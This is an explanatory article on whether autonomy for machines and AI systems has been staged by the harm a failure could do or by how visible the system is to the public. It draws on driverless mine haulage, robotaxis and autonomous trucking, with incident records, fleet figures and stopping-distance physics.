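# Staging AI autonomy by consequence of failure or by public visibility

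## What is the difference between staging autonomy by consequence and by visibility?

Staging autonomy means widening, in steps, what a machine or an AI system may do without a person in charge. Companies and regulators usually let a system act alone in one place under certain conditions, then loosen the conditions if things go well. The order of the stages varies a good deal between industries, and people tend to explain it in one of two ways. Some say autonomy arrives first where a failure does little harm, and others say it arrives first where few people would notice a failure. People often confuse the two ideas, probably because a fenced site far from any town often fits both descriptions, but the ideas lead to different advice.

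### The terms

Autonomy is a system's freedom to act without a person approving each act or standing ready to correct it. In this sense it depends more on permission than on skill. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents (AI models equipped with tools that let them act, such as running code or sending messages), instead defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is and where it works. The permission sense is more useful for questions about the order in which to grant autonomy, because a mediocre system can run unattended while a very capable one spends years under close supervision.

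Consequence of failure is the harm a failure can do. It includes severity (how bad the harm is), exposure (how many people a failure could reach and for how much of the time), and reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effect, and how much time, money and effort that takes). A failure can rate high on one of these and low on another. For example, sending a confidential file to the wrong address injures nobody, but it can't be undone.

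Consequence is only one part of risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) sets out an engineering account in which risk is a function of the severity of harm and its probability. That probability depends on how often hazards arise, how long the system operates where harm is possible, and how likely it is that a hazardous event can still be controlled. A hypothetical example shows how much time spent near people can matter. Suppose two driverless vehicles have the same software and autonomy, and each is heavy enough to kill. Each makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and recovers from half of its errors. On a city street, where somebody is nearly always within reach, a potentially fatal event happens about once in 20,000 hours. On a fenced site where somebody is within reach for one hour in a hundred, it happens about once in two million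 hours.

Whether either rate is acceptable depends on the human baseline, which is the rate of harm when people do the same task in the same setting. For a mine truck, that baseline has to come from the drivers who used to haul ore in that sort of mine, not from the average motorist.

Visibility is how likely the general public is to see a system at work or hear of its failures. A death at a remote mine may make the national news, whereas a fault in an insurer's back-office software may never become known outside the company.

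Finally, operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the places, speeds, weather and tasks in which a system is approved to act alone. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automotive engineers, gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on a defined military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on one set route. Staging autonomy mostly means changing conditions like these, and a change can raise the consequence of a failure, its visibility, or both.

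### Four machines

Crossing consequence with visibility gives four cells, and an ordinary machine fits each of them.

| | Few members of the public see it | Many members of the public see it |
|---|---|---|
| **A failure usually does little harm** | Warehouse robot | Pavement delivery robot |
| **A failure can kill** | Mine truck | Robotaxi |

A small warehouse robot that carries shelves may drop a box or block an aisle, in a building the public never enters. A delivery robot on the pavement is about as light and slow. It might bump someone's shin or get in the way of a wheelchair, and passers-by may film it. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, moves at traffic speed among people who never agreed to share the road with it, and its crashes are reported in the news.

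The mine truck's place in the table is debatable. A large one weighs hundreds of tonnes, so severity alone clearly puts it in the bottom row. But consequence also depends on exposure, and keeping everyone off the haul roads removes most of the danger. The truck would then move up to join the warehouse robot, and part of the contrast would be lost. Its current place therefore assumes that some people, such as those in pickups and service vehicles, still share the roads with it.

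### Two claims and two recommendations

The consequence claim is that autonomy came first where failure does little harm, and the visibility claim is that it came first where few people see it. On either claim, the warehouse robot would have come early and the robotaxi late, so the history of those two machines doesn't favour one claim over the other. Comparing mine trucks with pavement robots is more informative. If mine trucks ran alone first, that supports the visibility claim, and if pavement robots did, that supports the consequence claim.

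One comparison is weak evidence, and mines and pavements differ in more than harm and publicity. Private property is an obvious confounder. The consultancy Arthur D. Little describes off-highway vehicles, which work mainly or only on private land, as pioneers of autonomy, with hundreds running driverless in mines, warehouses and even golf courses. A private site keeps strangers out of the machine's way, keeps the machine out of public view, and spares the operator much of traffic law. Any of these could explain why autonomy started early there. We therefore need more cases, each judged separately on consequence and on visibility.

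Each historical claim has a matching recommendation. Staging by consequence means letting systems act alone first where a failure does little harm, then moving to higher-stakes uses as evidence of safety builds up. Staging by visibility means letting them act alone first where few people look, then moving them into public view once they work well. Either claim could be true even if its recommendation is bad advice. For example, companies may have had bad reasons for starting where nobody was watching.

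The argument for starting out of public view is that one dramatic accident in a city can turn people against a technology that would have saved lives. But staging by visibility places no limit on the harm. A company could follow the recommendation and begin with its deadliest machine, so long as only its own workers were near it. Staging by consequence has a drawback too, because early experience with minor failures may teach little about serious ones.

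### What people expected

In 2019 Bibhrajit Halder, chief executive of SafeAI, set out a familiar sequence for deploying autonomous vehicles in an article for the news site Axios, *Autonomy milestones in other sectors could build trust in AVs*. The sequence began with mines, factories and limited military uses, where autonomous vehicles already worked. Closed circuits in retirement communities and long-haul trucking circuits would come next, followed by highways and finally passenger cars fit for every road. Halder thought success in mining could also calm public worry about self-driving cars, which is close to the visibility recommendation. SafeAI makes industrial vehicles autonomous, so Halder had a commercial interest in the industrial stages of the sequence.

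The sequence orders settings by how constrained, or predictable, they are, not by how much harm a failure could cause. Halder describes mining as a setting where safety is paramount, and a truck on a highway can do more damage than a car in town. Constrained settings are often less dangerous to the public and less visible to it, but not always.

Other forecasters made different predictions for other reasons. The World Economic Forum's *3 autonomous vehicle trends to follow in 2019* (2019) predicted that the first autonomous vehicles on the road in meaningful numbers would belong to fleets carrying people around cities and suburbs. It cited the maturity of the technology and unsettled questions of liability, with fleet owners in a better position than private buyers. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car team and then ran the self-driving company Aurora, told the trade paper Transport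 Topics that trucking would be among the first uses for economic reasons. Alan Ohnsman of Forbes, quoted in Construction Equipment's *Construction Remains Ahead in Autonomous Vehicles*, expected farms, building sites and mines to move faster than cars and trucks, partly because they faced fewer legal barriers. Economics, law and liability may therefore explain a pattern that seems to confirm either claim.

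### The argument that costly failure slows adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known recent argument for something like the consequence claim. It separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from adoption, and argues that safety limits the speed of adoption wherever errors have serious consequences. Its evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as criminal risk scores. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression. The paper also cites a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor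 had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

Their example of this limit is self-driving cars. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. The loop took over two decades for cars because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before.

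This supports the consequence claim less than it first seems to, because Narayanan and Kapoor also maintain that adoption is slow where little is at stake. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If adoption is slow everywhere, slow adoption in risky fields cannot by itself show that risk is the cause. Two of their examples do offer some support. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, and Google's Gemini image generator mishandled historical figures. Both failures were very public, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that neither was in a highly consequential use. The companies had released both systems early and publicly, much as one would expect if the consequence claim were true.

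*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's whole account. It argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. This is a strong reply on adoption, but it settles little about autonomy, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment. The same objection applies to the sepsis tool, which only sent alerts to physicians. The self-driving car is the example from either side that bears most directly on permission to act alone, and it is a single case.

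### Why automation levels do not measure harm

Engineers already have scales of automation, but reading the order of autonomy off them would be a shortcut. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-step one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The most familiar today is SAE International's set of driving levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. At Level 3 it does all the driving but may call on a person to take over. At Level 4 it drives and also handles its own failures, within set operating conditions, and at Level 5 it does so anywhere a competent human could drive.

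SAE International defines each level by the roles of the person, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. Harm does not affect the level, so a vehicle confined to a military base at 25 miles per hour and a robotaxi in a crowded city centre are both at Level 4. Performance does not affect it either, because manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the system to do. If the person on call in a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car stays at Level 3. SAE also states that the numbers imply no order of merit or deployment, so treating progress from 1 to 5 as a staging plan is a misreading.

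SAE's levels cover only two of the four machines, because they apply to motor vehicles on roads that the public can use. A truck in a closed mine and a robot in a warehouse fall outside them, so the levels can't be applied to the low-visibility column of the table. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) also notes that the common definitions concentrate on road traffic. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the SAE scheme is still the most widely used among drivers, manufacturers and policymakers despite complaints about its clarity, and that it would be hard to write a clearly better replacement.

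Scales for AI agents also don't grade the harm a failure could cause. The five levels that *ARC* adopts are defined by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action, through an approver who steps in only for specified risky ones, to an observer who can only watch. *ARC* pairs higher levels with stricter controls, which is a sensible default. But an agent that sorts holiday photographs with nobody watching probably needs fewer controls than one that drafts bank transfers for a tired clerk to approve. Grading harm takes another kind of scale, like those in functional-safety standards for machinery and vehicles.

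### When autonomy has arrived

Comparing mines with streets or offices requires a single test for when autonomy entered a field. The test is the first commercial operation with no person on the spot able to take over. "Commercial" means that the system did work somebody needed and paid for, which excludes demonstrations and trials. Requiring that nobody on the spot can take over excludes cars with a safety driver, however little that driver has to do. This condition is close to what SAE International calls driverless operation, in which the vehicle may carry passengers but nobody aboard has the job of driving or standing by to drive. Unlike SAE's term, the test also applies off public roads. For a software agent, which has no physical location, the equivalent is that nobody approves or watches each action as it takes effect.

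SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which someone steers or brakes from elsewhere, from remote assistance, in which someone advises a vehicle that is stuck. In one of its examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. That vehicle still does all its own driving and passes the test, but a vehicle that a person steers over a radio link fails it, even if the cab is empty.

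The second half of the yardstick is scale today, because a date alone would give too much credit to a company that ran one truck for one customer. Thompson (2026), in *The physical AI divide*, an article sponsored by the network supplier Ericsson, reports more than 5,600 autonomous and "autonomous-ready" haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026. The total includes trucks that are only equipped to become autonomous later, so the number working without drivers must be smaller. Nordqvist (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads*, puts the fleet of one Chinese supplier, CiDi, at more than 1,700 vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines. Vehicle counts are also hard to compare across industries, since a haul truck may work around the clock and a delivery robot for a few hours at lunchtime. Hours or trips without a person on the spot would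 be the better measure, where operators publish them.

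## Why did driverless haulage begin in mines?

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, over unpaved roads built by the mine. Komatsu (2026), the Japanese equipment maker, dates the first commercial driverless system for this work to 2008. Its early customers were Codelco, Chile's state copper company, and Rio Tinto, which mines iron ore in the Pilbara, a hot and thinly populated region of Western Australia. Nobody sits in the cabs. In AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, the state regulator describes controllers who oversee the trucks from rooms on site and in Perth, about a thousand kilometres away. The trucks still drive themselves, so they meet the test for autonomy.

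### The fleets today

Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in April 2026, at Nevada Gold Mines in the United States. By then, customers had moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with Komatsu's driverless haulage system, according to Mining Connection's *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck* (2026).

The American maker Caterpillar says the iron ore miner Fortescue first used its system commercially in 2012, but an executive in an earlier Caterpillar announcement, *Milestone*, dates the first fleets to 2013. Caterpillar had 100 trucks running in 2017 and 690 at the end of 2024, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026) puts the number at 827 a year later. Komatsu's figure is a running total of trucks commissioned and Caterpillar's is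 the number at work, so the two figures don't show which fleet is larger.

Most of the recent growth in driverless mining trucks has been in China. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, put the world total at 1,070 trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cited a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. That forecast was much too low, as the data company GlobalData counted 3,832 in July 2025, according to Desai's *China Deployed 87% of the World's New Autonomous Mining Trucks Last Year*. Mines had added 1,752 trucks in a year, 1,528 of them in China.

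The Chinese supplier CiDi alone had shipped more than 1,900 autonomous mining trucks by August 2026, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). Rollins reports on the mining site Skillings that seven mines each run more than 100 of CiDi's trucks and that the largest fleet exceeds 220. Forecasts for China deserve more caution. The China National Coal Association expected 10,000 trucks by 2026, according to the Express Tribune's *China launches 100 AI-powered mining trucks in global first for automation*, but Thompson counted about 5,600 worldwide in July 2026. Either the forecast was far too high or the two figures cover different vehicles.

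### How a driverless mine works

Before a driverless truck makes a trip, surveyors map the mine's roads, intersections and dumping areas, and staff turn the survey into a digital model with lanes for the trucks. The excavator moves as it digs, so a control room worker, whom miners call a builder, keeps redrawing the lanes around it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a controller who said that one controller and one builder typically handle 25 trucks.

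Dispatch software assigns the truck to an excavator, then to a crusher or dump, and sets its route. The truck follows the route by satellite positioning, but it may enter a stretch of road only when the control system gives it permission. While it has that permission, no other driverless truck may enter the stretch. Railway signalling works in much the same way.

People still drive the water carts, graders, bulldozers and pickups, and the control system can't hold them back in the same way. Instead, each carries a beacon that reports its position and a screen that shows every nearby truck's "permission line", the stretch of road that truck may use. The control system also sets a boundary, or safety bubble, around each crewed vehicle, and a truck brakes if its permission line meets a bubble. A Fortescue spokeswoman said in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, published by Australia's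 Mining Monthly, that the company allows only specially fitted vehicles and trained people into its autonomous zones.

The truck also has lidar (laser ranging) and radar to detect obstacles that are not on the map, such as a fallen rock or a vehicle without a beacon. If the truck loses contact with the network, it stops where it is.

Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends most of these measures in its code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). The department advises operators to separate driverless trucks from crewed vehicles where possible, control who enters, start small, and choose equipment that shuts down to a safe condition when part of it fails. Under the code, an autonomous mine should be at least as safe as a crewed one could reasonably be, even when it loses communications.

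The scheme works poorly in rain. A truck cannot detect a wet road before its wheels slip, so a controller has to lower the speed limits. A controller in Perth depends on somebody in the pit to report the weather.

### A lethal truck with few people in reach

The truck in Nevada carries 290 tonnes of rock on top of its own weight. It can crush a pickup with or without a driver, so automation does not change how severe a collision can be. Mining Magazine lists the Caterpillar 793D among the models that can run driverless. The NSW Mine Safety Investigation Unit's *Investigation into a fatal collision* (2015) examines a death in 2013, when a crewed 793D and a Toyota Landcruiser collided at a coal mine in New South Wales.

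Automation mainly reduces people's exposure to accidents, because the person most often within reach of a haul truck is its driver. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH, 2022) counted 54 fatal haul-truck incidents at American surface mines between 2005 and 2021. Of these, 21 involved a berm, the earth bank along the edge of a haul road, and 12 happened at dump points. In both settings the likely victim is the driver, who goes over the edge with the truck. *Fatality Alert* (2025), from the US mine safety regulator, MSHA, describes one such death, in which a truck went over a berm into a water-filled pit. Without a driver, the same fall would kill nobody unless someone was below.

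If that reading is right, an empty cab removes the usual victim from about 60% of the fatal incidents. It offers less protection in the 13 that involved pedestrians or other vehicles. Those victims included people in parked pickups and one person in a portable toilet, whom a driverless truck could also hit. Mines reduce that risk by keeping people away from the trucks. At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, according to Pitts, 33 driverless trucks were operating by August 2025 while seven staffed trucks worked in a separate area.

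People are never completely separated from the trucks, though, because someone has to water the roads, refuel and repair the trucks and, at most mines, run the excavator that loads them.

### Collisions and near misses

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents published by the Western Australian regulator for 2010 to 2021. The summaries included no deaths. In the most common type of incident, with 18 cases, a crewed vehicle strayed across a truck's permission line and the truck braked, but seven of these cases still ended in a collision.

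The best-documented collision happened on a night shift in August 2014. The control room had directed a truck to turn right and loop round to stop under an excavator's bucket. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the turn was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the trucks but did not realise where this one was going. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart, too fast to stop in time, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The sensors and brakes appear to have worked, but the mine had changed its digital map without telling the people on the road.

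Vehicles end up in the wrong place in crewed mines too. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a collision between a loaded haul truck and a light vehicle that supervisors had taken into a controlled area without following the entry procedure. Automation adds a new risk, because a driver may now trust the truck to stop. In one of the 53 summaries, a light vehicle continued through an intersection and passed within 10 metres of a braking truck, and its driver never reported it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver was relying on the truck's brakes, which could have been fatal on a wet road.

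Ten of the 53 incidents were slides on wet roads. In March 2019, after heavy rain, an empty driverless truck slid out of its lane and hit a loaded driverless truck. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* attributes the collision, at one of BHP's Pilbara mines, to road conditions rather than a fault in the control system. Human drivers notice rain and slow down, however, so this explanation is only partly reassuring.

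Several of the other incidents involve trucks stopping when they lose communications, which looks like the simplest safeguard. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when the Wi-Fi failed. After the connection returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it. It stayed still for a time, then backed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think something evidently failed. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a truck had stopped during an outage and the excavator operator had climbed out of the cab. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back, and the truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, and the state's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects.

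The third case came closest to killing someone. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped. Staff believed that both trucks had lost contact, and sent two workers to drive them away by hand. The trucks had actually stopped because crewed vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles were keeping the trucks from moving. When colleagues switched off the last of those vehicles, its bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns and set off. One worker got into a cab and took control, while the other stepped out of the way.

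In all three cases the trucks stopped properly, and the danger came from the restart. A stationary truck is safe to approach only if nothing can set it moving again. The workers in the third case had no such assurance, because the trucks were in "exception mode", which pauses a truck, when they should have been in the suspended state that makes it safe to board.

Incidents have continued as the fleets have spread. Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) describes two accidents at the world's largest copper mine, in Chile. One truck hit a mechanical shovel and another overturned. The union reported no injuries but called the accidents a warning. BHP, which runs the mine, replied that nobody had been exposed to danger in the collision with the shovel.

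### How good is the safety record?

Manufacturers present the safety record as close to perfect. Mining Magazine, for example, relays Caterpillar's figure of 147 million kilometres without a lost-time injury. A lost-time injury is one that keeps someone off work, so the claim could be true even if a driverless truck had caused minor injuries like those of the water cart driver. The figure is also Caterpillar's own, and mines publish little that would let outsiders check it.

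Independent research gives a more mixed picture. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, examined 998 haul-truck incidents at one Western Australian mine while it switched from crewed to driverless trucks. They calculated an average of 968 incidents per million hours for crewed trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of about 11%. The study is also the source of a figure that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues repeat, a fall of over 90% in the site's incident rate. The site's highest yearly rate was 858, but the combined rate for both types of truck can't be lower than both of their averages. Because the figures are inconsistent, neither comparison deserves much weight.

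The kinds of incident are more informative than the rates. Drivers were hurt in 136 of the 566 incidents with crewed trucks, often in the back, neck or shoulder, from long hours in the seat and the jolt of heavy loading. Technicians were hurt in three of the 432 incidents with driverless trucks. The driverless trucks still left their lanes and braked for crewed vehicles, but hardly anyone was there to be injured. Staff had logged many of the driverless incidents as financial losses, so a search of the mine's safety records alone would have missed them.

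Deaths are too rare to show whether driverless trucks are safer than crewed ones. Western Australia's regulator counted five fatal haul-truck incidents from 2000 to 2012, about one every two and a half years. If driverless trucks did half the state's haulage for a decade and were exactly as deadly as crewed ones, we would expect about two fatal incidents, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of none. A decade without one would be encouraging, but it could easily be luck.

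The strongest argument that driverless trucks are safer is that they have no driver on board to be killed. The evidence on collisions is weaker. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that Rio Tinto saw about a tenth as many collision near-misses at its driverless sites, but that comparison comes from the company and doesn't show how the same trucks would do on a public road.

### Why mines?

Money is the best-documented reason. According to CIO Australia's *Fortescue driverless truck involved in low speed crash*, Australia's iron ore miners turned to autonomous vehicles to cut costs, because the vehicles work without breaks and drive more efficiently. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code also treats automation as a commercial decision, made for expected gains in productivity, efficiency and safety. A truck that works day and night needs several drivers on rotating shifts, and a remote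 mine has to fly them in and house them, so doing without a driver saves more there than in a city.

Control over the site explains why mines managed driverless haulage first better than the cost of drivers does, since taxi firms and road hauliers pay for drivers too. A mining company builds the roads its trucks use, puts a beacon in every vehicle, trains everyone who enters and can halt the whole fleet in a storm. Rio Tinto has similar control over its railway to the port, and its trains also run without drivers. According to the trade magazine MINE, haulage suits automation better than drilling or blasting because it follows repeatable routes in controlled surroundings. The Department of Mines and Petroleum warns that some sites are still unsuitable, and the benefits are clearest where a mine moves rock in bulk.

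A single regulator probably made it easier for driverless haulage to begin in mines, but the regulator did not set out stages in advance. Western Australia approved its safety code for autonomous mining only in September 2015 (Department of Mines and Petroleum, *Autonomous safety code a world first*, 2015), seven years after Komatsu's commercial start. Mine operators and equipment makers helped to write the code, which requires a company to submit a safety plan for each autonomous project but leaves most of the details to the company. In practice, the industry chose where to begin, and the regulator later wrote down good practice.

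It is harder to say how much low public attention helped. The companies advertised each milestone, and the Christmas Creek collision made the news even though it was slow and hurt nobody. But the fleets kept growing through years of collisions, and a financial analyst quoted by CIO Australia dismissed the Christmas Creek one as something that happens from time to time. People might have been less patient with a driverless car that backed into a parked car on a busy street. Those who objected were mostly union representatives, whose members work beside the trucks.

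The public sees none of the machines inside a mine, so comparing them helps separate severity from visibility. If severity had set the order of automation, blast-hole drills should have come first, because they move slowly and are unlikely to kill anyone in a collision. But Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that by 2022 the most common automated fleets were driverless surface trucks and semi-autonomous underground loaders, ahead of drills. This favours cost and repetition over severity as the explanation, but the comparison is only suggestive because the figures are numbers of installations, not starting dates.

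### Verdict on consequence and visibility

Mine haulage partly supports the claim about consequence. A haul truck can do about as much harm as any vehicle, but few people were exposed to it, so a failure could be expected to hurt far fewer people than the truck's weight suggests. The companies made exposure low themselves, by emptying the cab and controlling the site. Haulage had been dangerous work, which is part of why removing the driver was worthwhile, so the companies did not choose it because failure there was already safe.

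The visibility claim fits better. The public seldom sees these trucks, and they were at work roughly a decade before delivery robots began to use pavements without minders, which is the order the claim predicts. But it is doubtful that low visibility caused that order. The companies and regulators cite cost and control of the site as reasons, and those would have favoured mines even if the public could easily see the trucks.

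## Why are robotaxis ahead of driverless trucks?

A public highway can't keep almost everyone away from a driverless truck the way a mine can. Even so, many people in the industry expected long-distance freight to lose its drivers before city taxis did. Halder's 2019 sequence, for example, put trucking circuits ahead of passenger cars that could use any road. The expectation was reasonable. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, notes that long-distance trucking looks well defined because it mostly means driving down a highway along a known route. A taxi driver has to cope with cyclists, double-parked vans and people who step off the kerb without looking.

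The forecast was wrong by more than four years. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless taxi rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. Aurora, which Urmson runs, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025.

Some trucks did run earlier. In December 2021 TuSimple sent a heavy truck about 80 miles through Arizona with nobody aboard, as a demonstration. The same year Gatik took the driver from behind the wheel of box trucks that carried groceries for Walmart on a seven-mile route in Arkansas. That was commercial work, less than two years behind Waymo, but a box truck on a short local route is much lighter and slower than a loaded articulated truck on an interstate.

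### Waymo and Aurora in numbers

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state utilities commission data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. The company had counted 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, when it had roughly 2,500 cars and served Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

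Aurora had covered 1,200 driverless miles when it launched. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that the total passed 100,000 by October 2025, when the company also announced a second route, of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. The total reached 250,000 in January 2026 and 440,000 by June. Waymo's September 2025 total was about 290 times Aurora's total nine months later. Even if each of Waymo's California rides were only a mile long, they would add up to Aurora's June total in about nine days. Aurora wasn't catching up either, since its totals imply about 50,000 miles a month in late 2025 and about 40,000 a month in the first half of 2026.

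Aurora's plans are much larger than its fleet. In late 2025 it expected to have 10 driverless trucks running by the end of that year, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Aurora had 25 trucks operating in late July 2026 and that Urmson expected a couple of hundred by December. Only 20 to 25 trucks of the new model were due by the end of September, which left at least 150 for the last three months of the year. Roush Industries, the engineering firm that fits Aurora's equipment to the trucks, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Even at that rate, 150 trucks would take nearly two months, so the target left little room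 for delay.

Waymo also has a crash record long enough to compare with human drivers. By the company's own calculation, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death over those 127 million miles than people would have had driving the same distance in the same cities. The calculation depends on estimates of how often people crash, since drivers don't report every collision, but the gap is wide enough that a moderate error in those estimates wouldn't eliminate it. Aurora's mileage is far too small for such a comparison, and Waymo's results come mostly from city streets, so they are weak evidence of how safe a driverless truck would be on an interstate.

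### What speed and weight do

A vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A loaded truck of 36 tonnes at 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour) carries about 15 megajoules. A 2.3-tonne taxi at 13 metres per second (29 miles per hour) carries about 0.2 megajoules. The truck has about 16 times the mass and a little over twice the speed, and because speed is squared, it has nearly 80 times the energy.

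| | Loaded truck on a highway | Taxi on a city street |
|---|---|---|
| **Energy of motion** | 15.1 megajoules | 0.19 megajoules |
| **Distance to stop, dry road** | 122 metres | 25 metres |
| **Distance to stop, wet road** | 216 metres | 37 metres |
| **Jolt to a stationary 1.8-tonne car it hits** | 28 metres per second | 7 metres per second |

The stopping distances are illustrative. Each is the distance the vehicle travels in the one second it takes to detect a hazard and engage the brakes, plus the braking distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. On a dry road, the truck decelerates at 4.5 m/s², close to what the US braking standard for heavy tractors requires, and the taxi at 7 m/s². On a wet road, both are assumed to brake half as hard.

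The truck's long stopping distance comes mainly from its speed and partly from its weaker braking. Mass doesn't appear in the formula for braking distance, because a heavier vehicle presses harder on the road and so gets more grip. Weight matters more in the collision. When a truck hits a stationary car and the two move on together, the car reaches nearly the truck's original speed. The last row of the table gives this sudden change in the car's speed, which is a fair guide to how badly its occupants will be hurt.

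The truck's sensors have to detect a hazard from at least the truck's stopping distance. On the wet road, that means detecting a tyre or a stalled car more than 200 metres ahead. At that range, a tyre half a metre wide spans about an eighth of a degree of the sensor's view, compared with three quarters of a degree at the taxi's 37 metres. A laser pulse reflected off the same surface returns about 3% as much light as it would at 37 metres. A longer view also includes more objects that the software can mistake for hazards, such as a plastic bag or a sign on a bend, and braking hard for a false alarm at highway speed endangers the people behind.

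The 80-to-1 ratio overstates the difference in consequence, however. A taxi at 13 metres per second can easily kill a pedestrian, and pedestrians are common on city streets but almost absent from interstates. A taxi also often carries passengers, while a driverless freight truck may have nobody aboard. The taxi may well put more people at risk.

Removing the driver from a truck improves safety less on a highway than in a mine, because the victim of a highway truck crash usually isn't the truck driver. Nearly 6,000 people died in crashes with large trucks in the United States in 2022, and about 70% of them were in other vehicles. Removing the driver makes those people safer only if the software drives better than the driver did.

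### Spare brakes and an observer

A truck driver is also the backup for the truck's machinery. If the power steering fails or a brake circuit loses pressure, the driver can turn the wheel by force or use another brake to get the truck to the roadside. Without a driver, a 36-tonne truck travelling at 65 miles per hour needs a second system for braking, steering and electrical power, and a computer that can use it to stop safely if the main one fails.

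Those parts belong to the basic vehicle, so the companies that write the driving software depend on truck makers to supply them. Truck makers have moved slowly. Volvo plans to start driverless work with its own factory-built model in the first quarter of 2027, TTNews reports. Paccar, which owns Kenworth and Peterbilt, said in July 2026 that it doesn't yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Waymo had an easier task, because it could choose one car model and equip a few thousand for its own fleet.

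Aurora launched its driverless service with Paccar trucks in May 2025. A couple of weeks later, Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs. Aurora agreed, but said that the observers would not drive and that the trucks were safe without them. Paccar said it was concerned about prototype parts in its trucks. It may also have worried about public visibility, since photographs of a crash would show the badge of its Peterbilt brand, but that is a guess.

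Aurora's trucks met the test for autonomy for about two weeks in 2025, until Aurora put observers in the front of the cab. An observer there can presumably take over, whatever the company's instructions are. To get observers out again, Aurora bought tractors from another maker, International, and launched them in July 2026. Its trucks probably covered nearly all of the 440,000 miles to June with somebody in the cab. The software did the driving, so those miles are good evidence about the software, but they are weak evidence that Aurora was ready to run trucks with nobody in the cab.

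### Weather and money

Bad weather idled Aurora's trucks about 40% of the time in 2025. Rain scatters laser light and makes the road slippery, and strong wind pushes a high trailer sideways. In the table, rain adds 12 metres to the taxi's stopping distance and more than 90 to the truck's, which helps explain why rain is a bigger problem for trucks. A mine controller can slow every driverless truck when it rains, but Aurora can't slow the rest of the traffic on an interstate.

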